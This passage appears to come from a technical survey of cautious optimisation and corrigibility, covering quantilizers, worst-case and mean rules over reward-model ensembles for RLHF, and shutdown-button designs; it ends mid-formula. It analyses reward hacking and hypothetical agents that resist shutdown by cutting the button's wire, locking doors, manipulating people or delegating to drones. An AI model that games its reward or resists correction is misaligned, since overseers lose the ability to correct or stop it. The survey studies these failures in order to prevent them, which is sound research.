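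Taylor had proved years earlier that when the designer instead knows a limit on the average absolute error, the best policy is exactly a quantilizer. With Gillen's kind of limit, the best policy sometimes also leaves out the highest-ranked options because their estimates are too uncertain. Gillen demonstrated this only on small artificial examples.

A looser limit makes the method more cautious. Gillen cites a theoretical limit of about 16 per cent on the error of a program that recognises handwritten digits, when its actual error was about 1.8 per cent. An agent that relied on a limit about nine times the actual error would have to hold back much more than it needed to. A set of test examples can give a tighter limit, provided they come from the same distribution as the cases the limit covers.

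Gillen hopes to use such agents for specific tasks, like running an experiment, without first specifying everything people value. The AI would only have to recognise when an outcome is unfamiliar, which may be much easier than knowing how good it is. For long plans, Gillen suggests sampling one action at a time, with each choice depending on the earlier ones, so that the whole sequence has the right distribution. A commenter doubted that exact ways of splitting up a plan like this are common. Gillen agreed it might be hard and hoped approximate ones would be good enough, but hadn't shown this.

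It also isn't obvious why an agent with a distribution over utility functions shouldn't maximise the average. Gillen answers that maximising would select for errors in the distribution. *AISC team report soft optimization Bayes and Goodhart*, from a 2023 research project on the same subject, reports that the team spent much of its time asking what an agent would have to know about its utility function for maximising expected value to be the wrong procedure.

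Even a good limit on an agent's choices may not carry over to what it builds. A quantilizer might create a successor or modify itself, and the new system might be an ordinary maximiser. Gillen's best guess at a remedy is to penalise policies that gain much more power than one would expect of a quantilizer. Gillen also concedes that quantilization limits an AI's capabilities in a way its operators will want to bypass. LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a design anyone could build.

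## Learned reward functions: taking the lowest score or the mean

The designers in the previous section write their list of utility functions by hand. Machine-learning researchers usually infer a reward function from data instead, such as people's choices between two answers. The data seldom single out one function, because two functions can match on every example and still differ in situations the examples don't cover. Each function that remains a candidate is a scenario.

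The disagreement matters under optimisation because a system that searches for the highest score tends to find whatever the reward function overrates, like the one misvalued plan among a thousand in the first section. Researchers call this reward hacking. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that a reward function must not only fit existing labels but also be reliable in the cases that optimisation will reach. An agent can reduce the risk by keeping several candidate reward functions and rating each action by their mean score, their lowest score, or something in between.

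### A reward function as evidence

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) start with a proxy, a reward function that a designer wrote by hand. They treat the proxy as evidence about what the designer wants and assume she chose it because it leads to good behaviour in the training environment she had in mind. It may provide little evidence about what she wants in other environments.

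A trajectory ξ is one complete path, and φ(ξ) counts its features, such as the number of grass squares it crosses. The reward is w · φ(ξ), where w is a list of weights. If w̃ is the proxy and φ̃ is the average feature count of the behaviour it produces in training, the posterior for the true weights is

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β · w · φ̃) / Z(w).

A larger β means more confidence in the designer. Z(w) adds up the same exponential over all the proxies she could have written.

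In the main example, a robot must reach a target quickly while staying off the grass. The training maps contain only dirt, grass and targets, but the test maps also contain lava. No proxy could have led the robot over lava in training, so neither the exponential nor Z(w) depends on the lava weight. If the prior treats that weight as independent of the others, the weight's posterior is the same as its prior.

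Suppose three lava weights are equally likely:

| Route | Lava = −10 | Lava = 0 | Lava = +10 | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirt path | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Short cut over one lava square | −2 | 8 | 18 | 8 | −2 |

A robot that maximises the mean takes the short cut. It behaves exactly like a robot that is certain of the average weights, so its uncertainty has no effect. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore draw a sample of weights from the posterior and have the robot choose the path whose lowest reward across the sample is highest, which is the dirt path. The figures would be the same if the strange square held a giant pot of gold, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would avoid that too. They expect the robot will have to ask the designer further questions.

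Sampling keeps most far-fetched reward functions out of the scenario set, much as the posterior does for Cohen and Hutter's agent. But drawing more samples to get a better estimate also makes the robot more pessimistic, because improbable reward functions are more likely to be included. A reward function with a posterior probability of 1 per cent has about a 39 per cent chance of appearing among 50 samples and a 99 per cent chance of appearing among 500.

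### One minimum for the path or one for each step

The robot can take the minimum once for the whole trajectory or separately at every step:

max over ξ of minᵢ wᵢ · φ(ξ)

max over ξ of Σₜ minᵢ wᵢ · φ(sₜ).

Suppose one sample gives marsh a weight of −10 and ice +10, and another gives the reverse. A path that crosses one square of each has a reward of 0 under both samples. The step-by-step rule scores it at −20, although no sample gives that result. The drone's double headwind arose in the same way, from winds instead of reward functions.

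Even so, the step-by-step rule did substantially better in preliminary tests. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suspect that this is because they had few samples. The trajectory rule works only if a single sample gives low weights to every dangerous terrain, whereas the step-by-step rule needs only one suitable sample for each terrain. Suppose there are ten samples and five dangerous terrains, and each sample has a 50 per cent chance of giving any one terrain a low weight. The trajectory rule then has about a 27 per cent chance of getting the samples it needs, and the step-by-step rule has a chance of over 99 per cent. Combining scores from different samples is unrealistic, but it makes up for a poor approximation of the posterior.

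The minimum also needs a reference point, for the same reason that the utility functions in the previous section needed a common zero. If the features of one action are all set to zero, that action has a reward of 0 under every sample. The robot then chooses it unless the other action is better under all of them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three reference points:

- The starting state has a reward of zero, so the robot tends to stay put when it is very uncertain.
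- The average behaviour in training has a reward of zero, so the robot tends to act as it would have acted there.
- The reference point depends on the rewards of all the available trajectories, so a path scores well if it compares well with the alternatives.

The second did best. The researchers think this is because the test maps were similar to the training maps, and they expect the right choice to vary with the situation.

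The main experiment measured how often the robot entered lava. The worst-case robot reliably avoided it when each terrain had its own feature. In a harder version, the robot received 50 numbers for each square, none of which identified lava. It still avoided lava fairly well if the proxy was a linear function of those numbers. It did much worse if the proxy used the output of a classifier, because the classifier might label lava as a target before the robot considered any rewards. The method also requires a prior that includes something close to the true reward function.

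### Several reward models for one language model

Developers of language models use a similar kind of inference in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. It usually relies on the Bradley–Terry formula,

P(people prefer answer 2 to answer 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(r₁ − r₂)),

where r₁ and r₂ are the model's scores for the two answers. The developers then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. A simpler method, best-of-n sampling, draws n answers and returns the one with the highest score.

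*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) introduced a way to measure the damage without hiring many people. A "gold" reward model stands in for human judgement and labels the data from which other reward models learn. As optimisation continues, the score from the learned model keeps rising, while the gold score rises at first and then falls. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the initial rise in the gold score is roughly proportional to the square root of the KL divergence from the original language model.

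Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used this set-up to test ensembles, which are groups of reward models trained for the same purpose. If model i gives an answer the score Rᵢ and there are k models, the three rules are:

- Mean: (1/k) · Σᵢ Rᵢ
- Minimum: minᵢ Rᵢ
- Variance penalty: mean − λ · (1/k) · Σᵢ (Rᵢ − mean)²

The last rule marks an answer down when the models disagree about it. With λ = 0.5, five models might produce these results:

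| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Minimum | Variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 3, 3, 2, 3, 4 | 3.0 | 2 | 2.8 |
| Bad, overrated by one model | 9, 3, 3, 2, 1 | 3.6 | 1 | −0.3 |
| Bad, overrated by all five | 8, 8, 7, 8, 9 | 8.0 | 7 | 7.8 |

The mean ranks the second answer above the good one. The minimum and the variance penalty correct that mistake, but all three rules rank the third answer first.

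*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) shows that the mean and the minimum are the two limits of the soft minimum from the section on human decisions, with k written as 1/β. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β) gives exactly the soft minimum. Otherwise, the penalized score can fall below every score in the ensemble. In the second row of the table it is −0.3, which is lower than any weighted average of the five models' scores could be, since the lowest of them is 1. The soft minimum there is about 2.1.

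With five models, the typical error in estimating the variance is about 71 per cent. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance penalty as the default for small ensembles, because the finer shape of the distribution is even harder to estimate from a few scores. Their argument is theoretical, so it doesn't show which rule produces better answers.

### What the first ensembles achieved

Coste and colleagues trained the five models in each ensemble on the same data with different random seeds. The gold model had 7 billion parameters, and the learned models had between 7 million and 1.3 billion. Human annotators often disagree in about a quarter of cases or more, so the researchers also ran a version with 25 per cent of the labels reversed.

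In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers per question, taking the minimum score or penalising variance showed no overoptimisation, while taking the mean showed some when the labels were noisy. Compared with the average single reward model, ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30 per cent with clean labels and about 75 per cent with noisy ones.

In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but eliminated it only when the researchers also penalised the language model for moving away from its original behaviour. A penalty weight of 0.01 was enough, with no notable loss of performance. With a single reward model, the weight had to be 0.2, which reduced performance significantly. When the mean score was the reward, disagreement within the ensemble grew about 2.5 times during training on noisy labels, compared with about 20 per cent under the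 variance penalty. This suggests that the language model trained on the mean was producing answers that only some of the reward models overrated.

Coste and colleagues say that taking the lowest score prevents overoptimisation as long as at least one reward model doesn't overestimate the true reward. This condition has to hold for every answer the optimiser can find, and the formula doesn't guarantee that it will.

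### Errors that all the models share

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested the condition with human-labelled data. They pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seeds, then made five reward models from each. The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, but their scores differed on answers that one of them had selected. When one of the largest reward models selected the best of 64 summaries, its average score for the selected summaries was 2.88. The average was 2.63 for other models from the same pretraining run and 2.35 for models from other runs. All three averages were 0.67 for a random summary.

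So models that share a pretraining run also share part of the error that the optimiser exploits. In Coste and colleagues' ensembles, every model came from the same pretrained model. Eisenstein and colleagues compared ensembles of that kind with ensembles from five pretraining runs, and the second kind did better. These are the second kind's win rates over the original language model, as judged by a larger reward model:

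| Task and size of reward models | Single model | Mean of five | Minimum of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, smallest | 68.5% | 72.1% | 72.7% |
| Summaries, largest | 85.3% | 90.0% | 88.3% |
| Assistant, smallest | 72.7% | 75.2% | 74.1% |
| Assistant, largest | 77.9% | 81.6% | 79.2% |

The ensemble helped in every row, but the minimum beat the mean only for summaries with the smallest models. Most of the benefit came from having several models, and taking the lowest score instead of the mean usually reduced it somewhat.

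Eisenstein and colleagues had to fix a zero point for the scores before they could take a minimum. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding a constant to all of a model's scores for one question doesn't change its predictions. But as with the farm AI's River function, the constant can determine which model gives the lowest score. They therefore added a small training penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

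Even the more varied ensembles failed when every member made the same mistake. The share of assistant answers written as lists rose from about 8 per cent in the human data to roughly 50 per cent. Training for quality doubled the length of summaries, while training for factual accuracy made them short and removed numbers, since a vague summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong. All the reward models gave these changes higher scores, so no rule for combining the scores could detect a problem.

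The reason is simple to write down. Let model i's score be the true reward plus a shared error b plus its own error eᵢ. Then

minimum score = true reward + b + minᵢ eᵢ.

Taking the minimum does not remove b, the error the models share. If the individual errors are independent and normal, the lowest of five is on average about 1.16 standard deviations below zero, so the lowest score is still too high on average whenever b is larger than 1.16 of those standard deviations. Adding models raises this threshold only slowly, to about 1.54 with ten models.

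Disagreement among the reward models in an ensemble is a poor guide to error. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites a 2022 experiment by Gleave and Irving in which an ensemble's uncertainty was only weakly related to its mistakes. Gleave and Irving suspected that the models were too similar because they all came from one language model.

Using better models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that when two models are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer substantially more often if they are more accurate, or if they share a developer or base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also finds that more capable models make more similar errors, especially if they were trained to follow instructions. Both papers study language models in general rather than reward-model ensembles, but developers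 build reward models from language models.

### When the minimum runs over groups of people

Reward models can also disagree because people do. An ensemble trained on everyone's choices together doesn't reveal this kind of disagreement, since each member learns much the same mixture of preferences, in which the majority counts for most. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, give each group u its own reward model and choose the policy π that achieves

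max over π of { minᵤ Eᵤ[r] − β · KL(π, π₀) },

where Eᵤ[r] is the policy's average reward according to group u's model and π₀ is the original language model.

The algorithm infers the groups by assigning each person to the reward model that best predicts her choices, refitting each model to the people assigned to it, and repeating. In each round of reinforcement learning, it finds the group with the lowest average reward and updates the policy to raise that group's reward.

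With a single reward model, minorities did badly. When two groups with different preferences were equally large, the model predicted the second group's choices with 70 per cent accuracy. When the first group was ten times larger, accuracy for the second fell to 42 per cent, which is worse than guessing. The resulting language models had these win rates against the original model, according to each group's preferences:

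| Training method | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| MaxMin | 57.5% | 60.0% |
| Single reward model, groups equal | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| Single reward model, first group ten times larger | 55.1% | 45.1% |

Using the minimum helped the second group without hurting the first. However, GPT-4 served as both the annotators and the judge, and there were only 50 test questions, so eight percentage points is about four questions. The MaxMin system also appears to have learned from users split evenly between the groups, which makes the second row the fairer comparison. In a smaller experiment with GPT-2, the minority made up 20 per cent of the data, so neither experiment tested a very small group.

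The size of a group has no effect on the minimum. Suppose one style of answer is worth 2 to a small group and 10 to everyone else, while another style is worth 3 to everyone. Taking the minimum selects the second style even if the group is one person in a thousand. That style has the higher average only if the group makes up more than seven eighths of the population. The worst-off group really exists, unlike the freak scenario, so Rawls's reason for giving it priority applies. But the clustering step determines who counts as a group, and using more clusters tends to produce smaller groups.

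A different problem arises if one group of annotators chooses at random. Their choices contain no information, so their reward model gives every answer about the same score. Once the other groups' rewards rise above that level, the random group is always the worst off, and every update optimizes for its uninformative scores. The unsolvable mazes had the same effect on the worst-case level generator. The arbitrary constant in the Bradley–Terry formula also matters here, because it can determine which group appears to be worst off.

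*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) applies the minimum to prediction instead, by reducing the loss of the group whose preferences the model fits worst. A group that chooses at random can still dominate this objective, because its average log loss can't be brought below ln 2, or about 0.69, while a consistent group's loss can be much lower. The paper also describes an objective between the worst-group and standard ones, which would limit a noisy group's influence but also protect a real minority less. Another option would be to subtract the lowest loss each group could achieve, as regret does, but this would require estimating that loss first.

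### Pessimism since 2025

Much recent work measures how unfamiliar an answer is, either in addition to or instead of how much several models' scores for it differ. This can catch shared errors, because an answer unlike anything in the training data loses points even if every reward model scores it highly. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) does this for best-of-n sampling by subtracting λ times an uncertainty estimate from each answer's score and returning the answer with the highest result. The penalty in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) depends on how far an answer's internal features depart from those of the language model before reinforcement learning. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) reduces the reward both when the model is uncertain and when the human preferences themselves are. Penalties for unfamiliarity have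 the same drawback as the lava-avoiding robot's caution, because unusually good answers are unfamiliar too and also lose points.

*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fine-tunes a single reward model to be pessimistic, so that it no longer overrates unusual answers. Developers normally keep a language model close to its original behaviour to prevent reward hacking. Removing this restriction led to reward hacking with the ordinary reward model, but improved the language model's performance with the pessimistic one.

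*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that best-of-n sampling gets worse once n passes a critical value, and that a pessimistic alternative achieves the lowest possible regret in the paper's framework. The best reward that any method can reach, including a pessimistic one, still depends on the reward model's average squared error and on how often the original language model produces good answers.

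Several papers keep the worst-case rule but limit the scenario set. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, the set contains every reward function that has a given correlation with the proxy. Its policies had a higher worst-case reward than those of an earlier method, ORPO, in every domain tested, but this comparison favours the new method because it is trained to maximise worst-case reward. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) takes the minimum over rewards implied by several trained language models, after re-centring each reward to deal with the arbitrary constant.

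In distributionally robust methods, the set contains probability distributions close to that of the preference data. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) measures closeness with the Wasserstein distance, which is based on how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) uses total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. If total variation is limited to 0.1, up to 10 per cent of the weight can move onto the examples the model handles worst. If people mislabelled many of those examples, training concentrates on the errors, as it does with a noisy group.

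Conservatism in one stage of training can also make reward hacking worse in the next. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) found this in reasoning models that first learn conservatively from fixed data and then continue learning from new answers. If the damage were proportional to the degree of conservatism raised to the power 1.5, for example, doubling the conservatism would multiply the damage by about 2.8. The second stage maximised the mean score of an ensemble of reward models, and the language model quickly found answers that only some of them overrated. Taking the lowest score instead can catch such errors.

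## Shutdown buttons: weighing "pressed" against "not pressed"

Even a cautious reward model can be wrong, and people may notice the error only once the system is running. They will then want to switch it off. Suppose the designers know which goal the system should follow after each instruction, but not which instruction people will give. Each instruction is then a scenario, and the difficulty is that the system can influence which one it receives through its actions.

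### Why a maximiser interferes with its button

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) describes an agent that cares only about making paperclips and that people want to shut down. If the agent allows shutdown, it makes 1 paperclip and has a 10 per cent chance of staying on long enough to make 2 more. If it resists, it makes none at first but has a 90 per cent chance of making 2 later. Allowing shutdown yields 1.2 paperclips on average and resisting yields 1.8, so the agent resists, even though it doesn't value survival for its own sake.

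An obvious repair, giving the agent some utility for shutting down after a press, makes it leave the button alone only if that utility exactly equals what it expects from carrying on. If the utility is lower, the agent still has a reason to prevent presses. If it is higher, the agent has a reason to press the button itself or frighten people into pressing it. Thornley cites two theorems suggesting that exact equality will be rare.

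Researchers disagree about how general the problem is. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) challenges an argument by Turner and colleagues that agents tend to avoid shutdown. One objection is that facts about most variations of an agent's goals reveal little about how a particular agent will behave. Another is that feasible technical solutions could remove the threat, and several of the proposed solutions use counterfactual scenarios.

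### Two interventions and a fixed weight

Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor developed the idea of scoring an agent as if its actions had no effect on the button. In the causal version, the agent chooses the policy π that maximises

a · E[ U_P | do(pressed), π ] + (1 − a) · E[ U_N | do(not pressed), π ],

where U_P is the utility function for after a press, U_N is the one for normal operation, and a is a fixed weight between 0 and 1. Since do() sets the button's state whatever else happens, the agent gains nothing by manipulating people. It can still see the button, and the formula rewards it for responding correctly.

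Suppose a is one half, the agent makes 10 chairs if it keeps running, and it loses 20 points if it fails to shut down after a press.

| Policy | do(pressed) | do(not pressed) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work, but stop after a press | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Cut the button's wire and work | −20 | 10 | −5 |
| Shut down at once | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average favours the obedient policy. Maximin doesn't distinguish it from shutting down at once, because both have a minimum of 0.

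The idea first appeared without do(), in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*. There the probability of a press comes from the agent's own behaviour, but the agent then treats the button's state as independent of what it does. In one example it has four actions:

| Action | Utility if not pressed | Utility if pressed |
|---|---|---|
| Shut down | 0 | 10 |
| Press the button, then shut down | 0 | 5 |
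| Make 10 paperclips, so that people press the button | 10 | 0 |
| Destroy the button and make 9 paperclips | 9 | 0 |

No single action is stable. If the agent shuts down, nobody presses the button, in which case it should have made 10 paperclips. If it makes the paperclips, people press the button, in which case it should have shut down. The only solution is to choose between these two actions with equal probability. Destroying the button would then score 4.5, while shutting down and making paperclips would each score 5.

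A ten-step version has a more serious flaw. People press the button once the agent has made 8 paperclips, and the agent then earns 1 point for each step it spends switched off. With even weights, each step is worth half a point whether the agent works or is off, so every policy that wastes no steps scores 5. One solution is to make 7 paperclips half the time and 10 the other half. When it makes 10, the agent keeps working for two steps after people have told it to stop. In the causal version, an agent that makes 8 paperclips and then obeys the button scores 6, because its response to a press counts.

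### Intervening on what people want

The forum essay *Stop button* applies the intervention to people instead of the button. Let B be 1 if someone presses the button and the AI shuts down, and 0 otherwise. Let V be the AI's ordinary goal, which may be a bad one. The AI maximises

B_s + V_f,

where B_s is the value B would have if people wanted to stop the AI, and V_f is the value V would have if nobody did. Locking people out lowers B_s, because people who want to press the button can't. If the AI presses the button itself, it lowers V_f. The author compares this to a fixed 50 per cent uncertainty about whether to stop, with people's wishes as evidence that the AI believes it can't influence. Unlike an intervention on the button, this gives the AI a reason to keep the button within people's reach.

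The author lists several side effects. Somebody who wants to stop the AI might trip on the way to the button, so the AI has a reason to monitor people closely and press the button for them as soon as it is sure what they want. It also has a reason to keep people alive, because dead people can't want to press the button, but this could mean keeping them alive in conditions worse than death. The AI has no reason to please people to keep them from pressing the button, because it assumes that its actions don't affect what they want.

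Delegation is a more dangerous side effect. The AI has no reason to connect the machines it builds to the button. In one example, the AI is turning the world into paperclips when people press the button. It stops, but its drones carry on and kill everyone, and both terms of the formula are still high. The AI even has a slight reason to delegate, because an accident or an animal might press its button when nobody wants it to stop. The author suggests adding a penalty for impact but hasn't worked out the details.

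### Soares's objections

Nate Soares of MIRI raised several objections in the comments. He argued that if the AI does something alarming and people run to the button, the AI might lock the doors and carry on, because their wish to press the button has ordinary causes and isn't the result of an intervention. The author replied that setting a variable to the value it already has changes nothing. If people want to stop the AI, B_s is the value of B, and locking the doors lowers it.

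Soares then described how the AI could test which term of the formula applies, by frightening people and watching whether they go to the button. If they don't, an intervention must be preventing them, and the AI can concentrate on V. The author had described a training procedure in which people might behave normally at first, then corrected it so that an intervention controls their wishes throughout. Soares answered that if an intervention could change those wishes at some unknown later time, the AI would have a reason to avoid shutdown until then.

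He eventually restated the idea in a way he considered progress. In this version, the AI is certain that a random process, independent of its own behaviour, determines how much people want to shut it down at each moment. It pursues B if that desire ever passes a threshold, and V otherwise. An AI with this belief has no reason to deceive people about whether its aims conflict with theirs.

But the belief is false, and Soares noted that someone could win money from the AI by betting that people will want to shut it down as soon as it acts frighteningly. He also doubted that training would produce the belief. A capable AI must learn to work out what causes what to be good at other tasks. Once deployed, it would see people reacting to it and could conclude that training was over.

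### When people react again and again

The author accepted a version of this last objection for uses beyond a stop button and explains it in *Information bottleneck for counterfactual corrigibility*. (A corrigible AI lets people correct, redirect or stop it.) Suppose an AI orders food for a meetup. In each training episode, the designers pick a dish at random, make the simulated people say they want it, and reward the AI if they get that dish. The AI learns to listen to people because what they say is its only evidence about which dish earns the reward.

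Real people react to suggestions. If someone objects to a dish just after the AI proposes it, that could be a coincidence, but not if it happens ten times. The AI can then infer that its suggestions cause the objections. The objections are no longer evidence about a dish picked in advance, so the AI has no reason to respect them.

Training on an average does little to prevent this. If one coincidence has a probability of 1 in 10, ten in a row have a probability of 1 in 10 billion. A policy that stops listening after the tenth loses almost nothing on average in training, yet it would fail at nearly every real meetup. The author thinks a stop button may avoid this problem, because the AI shuts down before it has seen many reactions.

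A worst-case objective would give the run of ten coincidences as much influence as any other scenario. For this reason, the author considers scoring the AI by its worst counterfactual, but rejects the idea because worst cases seem likely to be "extreme and unhelpful". For example, a scenario in which people state their wishes only after the food arrives could determine the choice, as the freak scenario did in the first table. The author also considers making the counterfactuals more realistic, but this usually gives the AI some control over when people react, which it could use to influence them.

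### Bad bets and backstops

An intervention on the button itself also leads to bad bets, as *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* explains. Suppose that after a press the agent should make tables instead of chairs, so money is equally useful in both scenarios, and that a is one half. Someone has put a finger on the button, which leads to a press 99 per cent of the time. The agent can buy a coupon that pays $1 if the button stays up. The coupon is worth about 1 cent, but at a price of c dollars the agent calculates its gain as

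½ · (−c) + ½ · (1 − c) = ½ − c,

so it will pay up to 50 cents. The finger doesn't affect the calculation because do() cuts the connection between the finger and the button. A trader could keep selling such coupons until the agent had no money left.

The second problem concerns backstops, the other ways people could stop the agent if the button failed. In the scenario do(not pressed), someone may push the button and find that nothing happens. People might then try to bomb the agent, which would reduce the number of chairs it makes. The agent therefore has a reason to prevent this in advance, for example by manipulating people. *Two problems* attributes both faults to the agent ignoring nearly all the situations that could really occur. A far-fetched scenario affects the agent's behaviour even though the objective is an average, because the weights don't depend on how likely the scenarios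 are.

### Learned weights with a lower bound

One remedy is to let the weights reflect evidence. Let s describe both people's behaviour and the state of the button, such as "finger on the button, button pressed". The agent maximises

Σₛ p(s | π′) · E[ Uₛ | do(s), π ],

where Uₛ is the goal that goes with the button's state in s. The probabilities come from a fixed policy π′, so the agent can't change them through its choice of π. Once it sees the finger, the scenario with a press has 99 times the weight of the other. The agent now pays only about 1 cent for the coupon and has little reason to defend itself against dismantling.

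But the agent can also become confident that nobody will press the button. Suppose that in the agent's faulty model, the chance of a press is one in a million, and the penalty for failing to shut down equals 1,000 chairs. Cutting the wire then carries an expected penalty of a thousandth of a chair, so the agent will cut it for any larger benefit. This defect is fatal because people need a shutdown button most when the agent's model is faulty.

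A lower bound on the weight of a press removes the defect. If people might behave in n different ways h, the agent maximises

a · Σₕ (1/n) · E[ U_P | do(h, pressed), π ] + (1 − a) · Σₛ p(s | π′) · E[ Uₛ | do(s), π ].

The agent can learn that a press is certain but not that it is impossible. With a = 0.1, cutting the wire at the start loses the agent at least 100 chairs, whatever the model predicts.

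Bad bets become smaller but don't disappear. Suppose a is 0.1, there is a finger on the button half the time, and the finger predicts the button's state with 99 per cent accuracy. The agent would pay these prices for coupons that are each worth 1 cent:

| What the agent sees | What the coupon pays for | Highest price |
|---|---|---|
| A finger on the button | No press | 0.9 cents |
| No finger | A press | 10.9 cents |

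An agent that always gives a button press some minimum weight will overestimate the probability of a press whenever the evidence puts it below that minimum. This does little harm if shutting down takes few resources, since the agent already has what it needs and gains nothing by preparing further. In a volatile world, it could do much more harm, because the agent might devote a large share of its resources to making sure its button survives every possible disaster. If a press only switches the agent from making chairs to making tables, learned weights without a lower bound are the better choice.

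### A minimum over the weights

A worst-case rule is another possible way to avoid bad bets. Instead of mixing learned and fixed weights, the agent could consider a set D that contains both, and maximise

min over γ in D of Σₛ γ(s) · E[ Uₛ | do(s), π ].

This doesn't work, because the agent will accept a large loss in the scenario where it scores higher in exchange for a slightly larger gain in the one where it scores lower. Suppose the probability of a press is 1 per cent under the first distribution and 50 per cent under the second. The agent would score 40 after a press and 60 without one, so its expected score is 59.8 under the first distribution and 50 under the second. The minimum is 50. Now suppose it can gain 9 points after a press by giving up 8 without one. The scores become 49 and 52, and the minimum expected score rises to 50.5, so the agent accepts. If the first distribution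 is correct, its expected score has dropped by nearly 8 points.

The minimum could also go inside the sum, as

Σₛ min over γ in D of γ(s) · E[ Uₛ | do(s), π ].

The agent would then combine weights from different distributions, much as the drone's planner combined two winds. The result also depends on where each utility function's zero is set, because the least favourable weight is the smallest one for a positive score and the largest one for a negative score.

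### Two subagents, each with a veto

In *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, Wentworth and Lorell divide the agent into two subagents. One maximises the normal utility function under do(not pressed), and the other maximises the shutdown utility function under do(pressed). If the subagents don't agree on an action at a given step, the agent takes a default action.

Each subagent is certain that the button will end up in the state that suits it. They therefore agree, before the button's state is known, that the normal-goal subagent will take control if nobody presses the button and the shutdown subagent will take control if somebody does. Until then, each can veto any action that it expects to be worse than the default. The shutdown subagent would veto building a machine that pursues the normal goal and resists shutdown. This arrangement sets a minimum for each scenario, as the shutdown baseline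 did for low-impact AI, but it differs from maximin because the subagents bargain over gains above the default.

The default action is hard to choose. If the default is to do nothing, a subagent that wants shutdown may be content with it and veto everything else, causing paralysis, as with opposed utility functions. Wentworth and Lorell therefore require an outcome that the shutdown subagent prefers to doing nothing. A commenter suggested adding an action that does nothing except give this subagent 1 point.

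The design also doesn't protect the button. The shutdown subagent expects a press even if someone removes the button, so it has no reason to object to the removal. The only safeguard is that the other subagent expects no press anyway, so it has no reason to remove the button. A commenter observed that both subagents would want to know the button's state accurately and might put the button in a vault full of sensors, where no person could reach it.

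Thornley asked whether the vetoes would prevent long-term investment. Suppose the default action yields 0 at every step, while investing yields −1 at the first step and 10 at every step after that:

- Default: 0, 0, 0, 0, …
- Invest: −1, 10, 10, 10, …

The shutdown subagent is certain that the agent will shut down at the second step, so it compares −1 with 0 and vetoes the investment. People would want the agent to invest unless an early shutdown was fairly likely. If the true probability of shutdown is x, the investment pays off with probability 1 − x. Even if it then brings only a single payment of 10, investing is worthwhile on average whenever x is below 90 per cent.

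Wentworth replied that these numbers belong to the first subagent. The second, the shutdown subagent, has a different utility function, which may not count the loss at all. This resolves the example if that subagent cares only about shutting down. But its veto then protects only what its utility function includes. If designers add other things, such as keeping enough money to shut down safely, the subagent could again veto an investment that uses some of that money.

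The number of subagents can also be a problem. For a button that people can press at any time, Wentworth and Lorell use one subagent for each possible time of the first press. Richer instructions need many more. Ten yes–no instructions have 1,024 combinations, and if each combination's subagent independently had a 1 per cent chance of vetoing a plan, at least one would almost certainly do so. Another commenter replied that subagents for neighbouring times would be nearly alike, so their vetoes wouldn't be independent.

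### Whether both subagents would control the button

Another commenter argued that the subagents could agree to manipulate the button in some circumstances. Suppose there are three equally likely situations. In the first, people press the button, and in the second, they don't. Both subagents get a utility of 0 in each of these. In the third, the AI gains control of the button, and the normal subagent gets 6 while the shutdown subagent gets −6.

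If each subagent simply conditions on the button's state, the scores depend on what the AI does in the third situation:

| The AI's plan if it controls the button | Normal subagent, given no press | Shutdown subagent, given a press |
|---|---|---|
| Press it | 0 | −3 |
| Leave it alone | 3 | 0 |

Both prefer to leave the button alone, so they agree to prevent a press whenever the AI does well. The plan moves the third situation from the average it hurts to the average it helps.

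Wentworth replied that this calculation uses ordinary conditional probabilities instead of do(). Under an intervention, all three situations remain possible whatever the plan is, so the normal subagent always scores (0 + 0 + 6)/3 = 2 and the shutdown subagent always scores −2. Neither gains anything from the plan. The commenter accepted this.

The intervention that solves this problem also brings back the bad bets, since both subagents act as if the button's state didn't depend on whether anyone presses it. Wentworth's first idea for a fix was to add a third subagent that uses an accurate model of the world to try to profit from the other two's bets, and is otherwise indifferent to what the agent does. He didn't know whether this would restore the incentive to influence the button.

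### Ignoring how long the agent will run

Thornley's own proposal doesn't need an intervention or a false belief. He calls a possible life of the agent a trajectory, and its length is the number of steps before shutdown. A POST-agent has "preferences only between same-length trajectories", so it never prefers a longer trajectory to a shorter one or the reverse. Given a direct choice between trajectories of different lengths, it chooses at random.

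In practice, most actions leave several lengths possible and change only their probabilities. With some further conditions on its preferences, Thornley proves that the agent then chooses the action X with the highest value of

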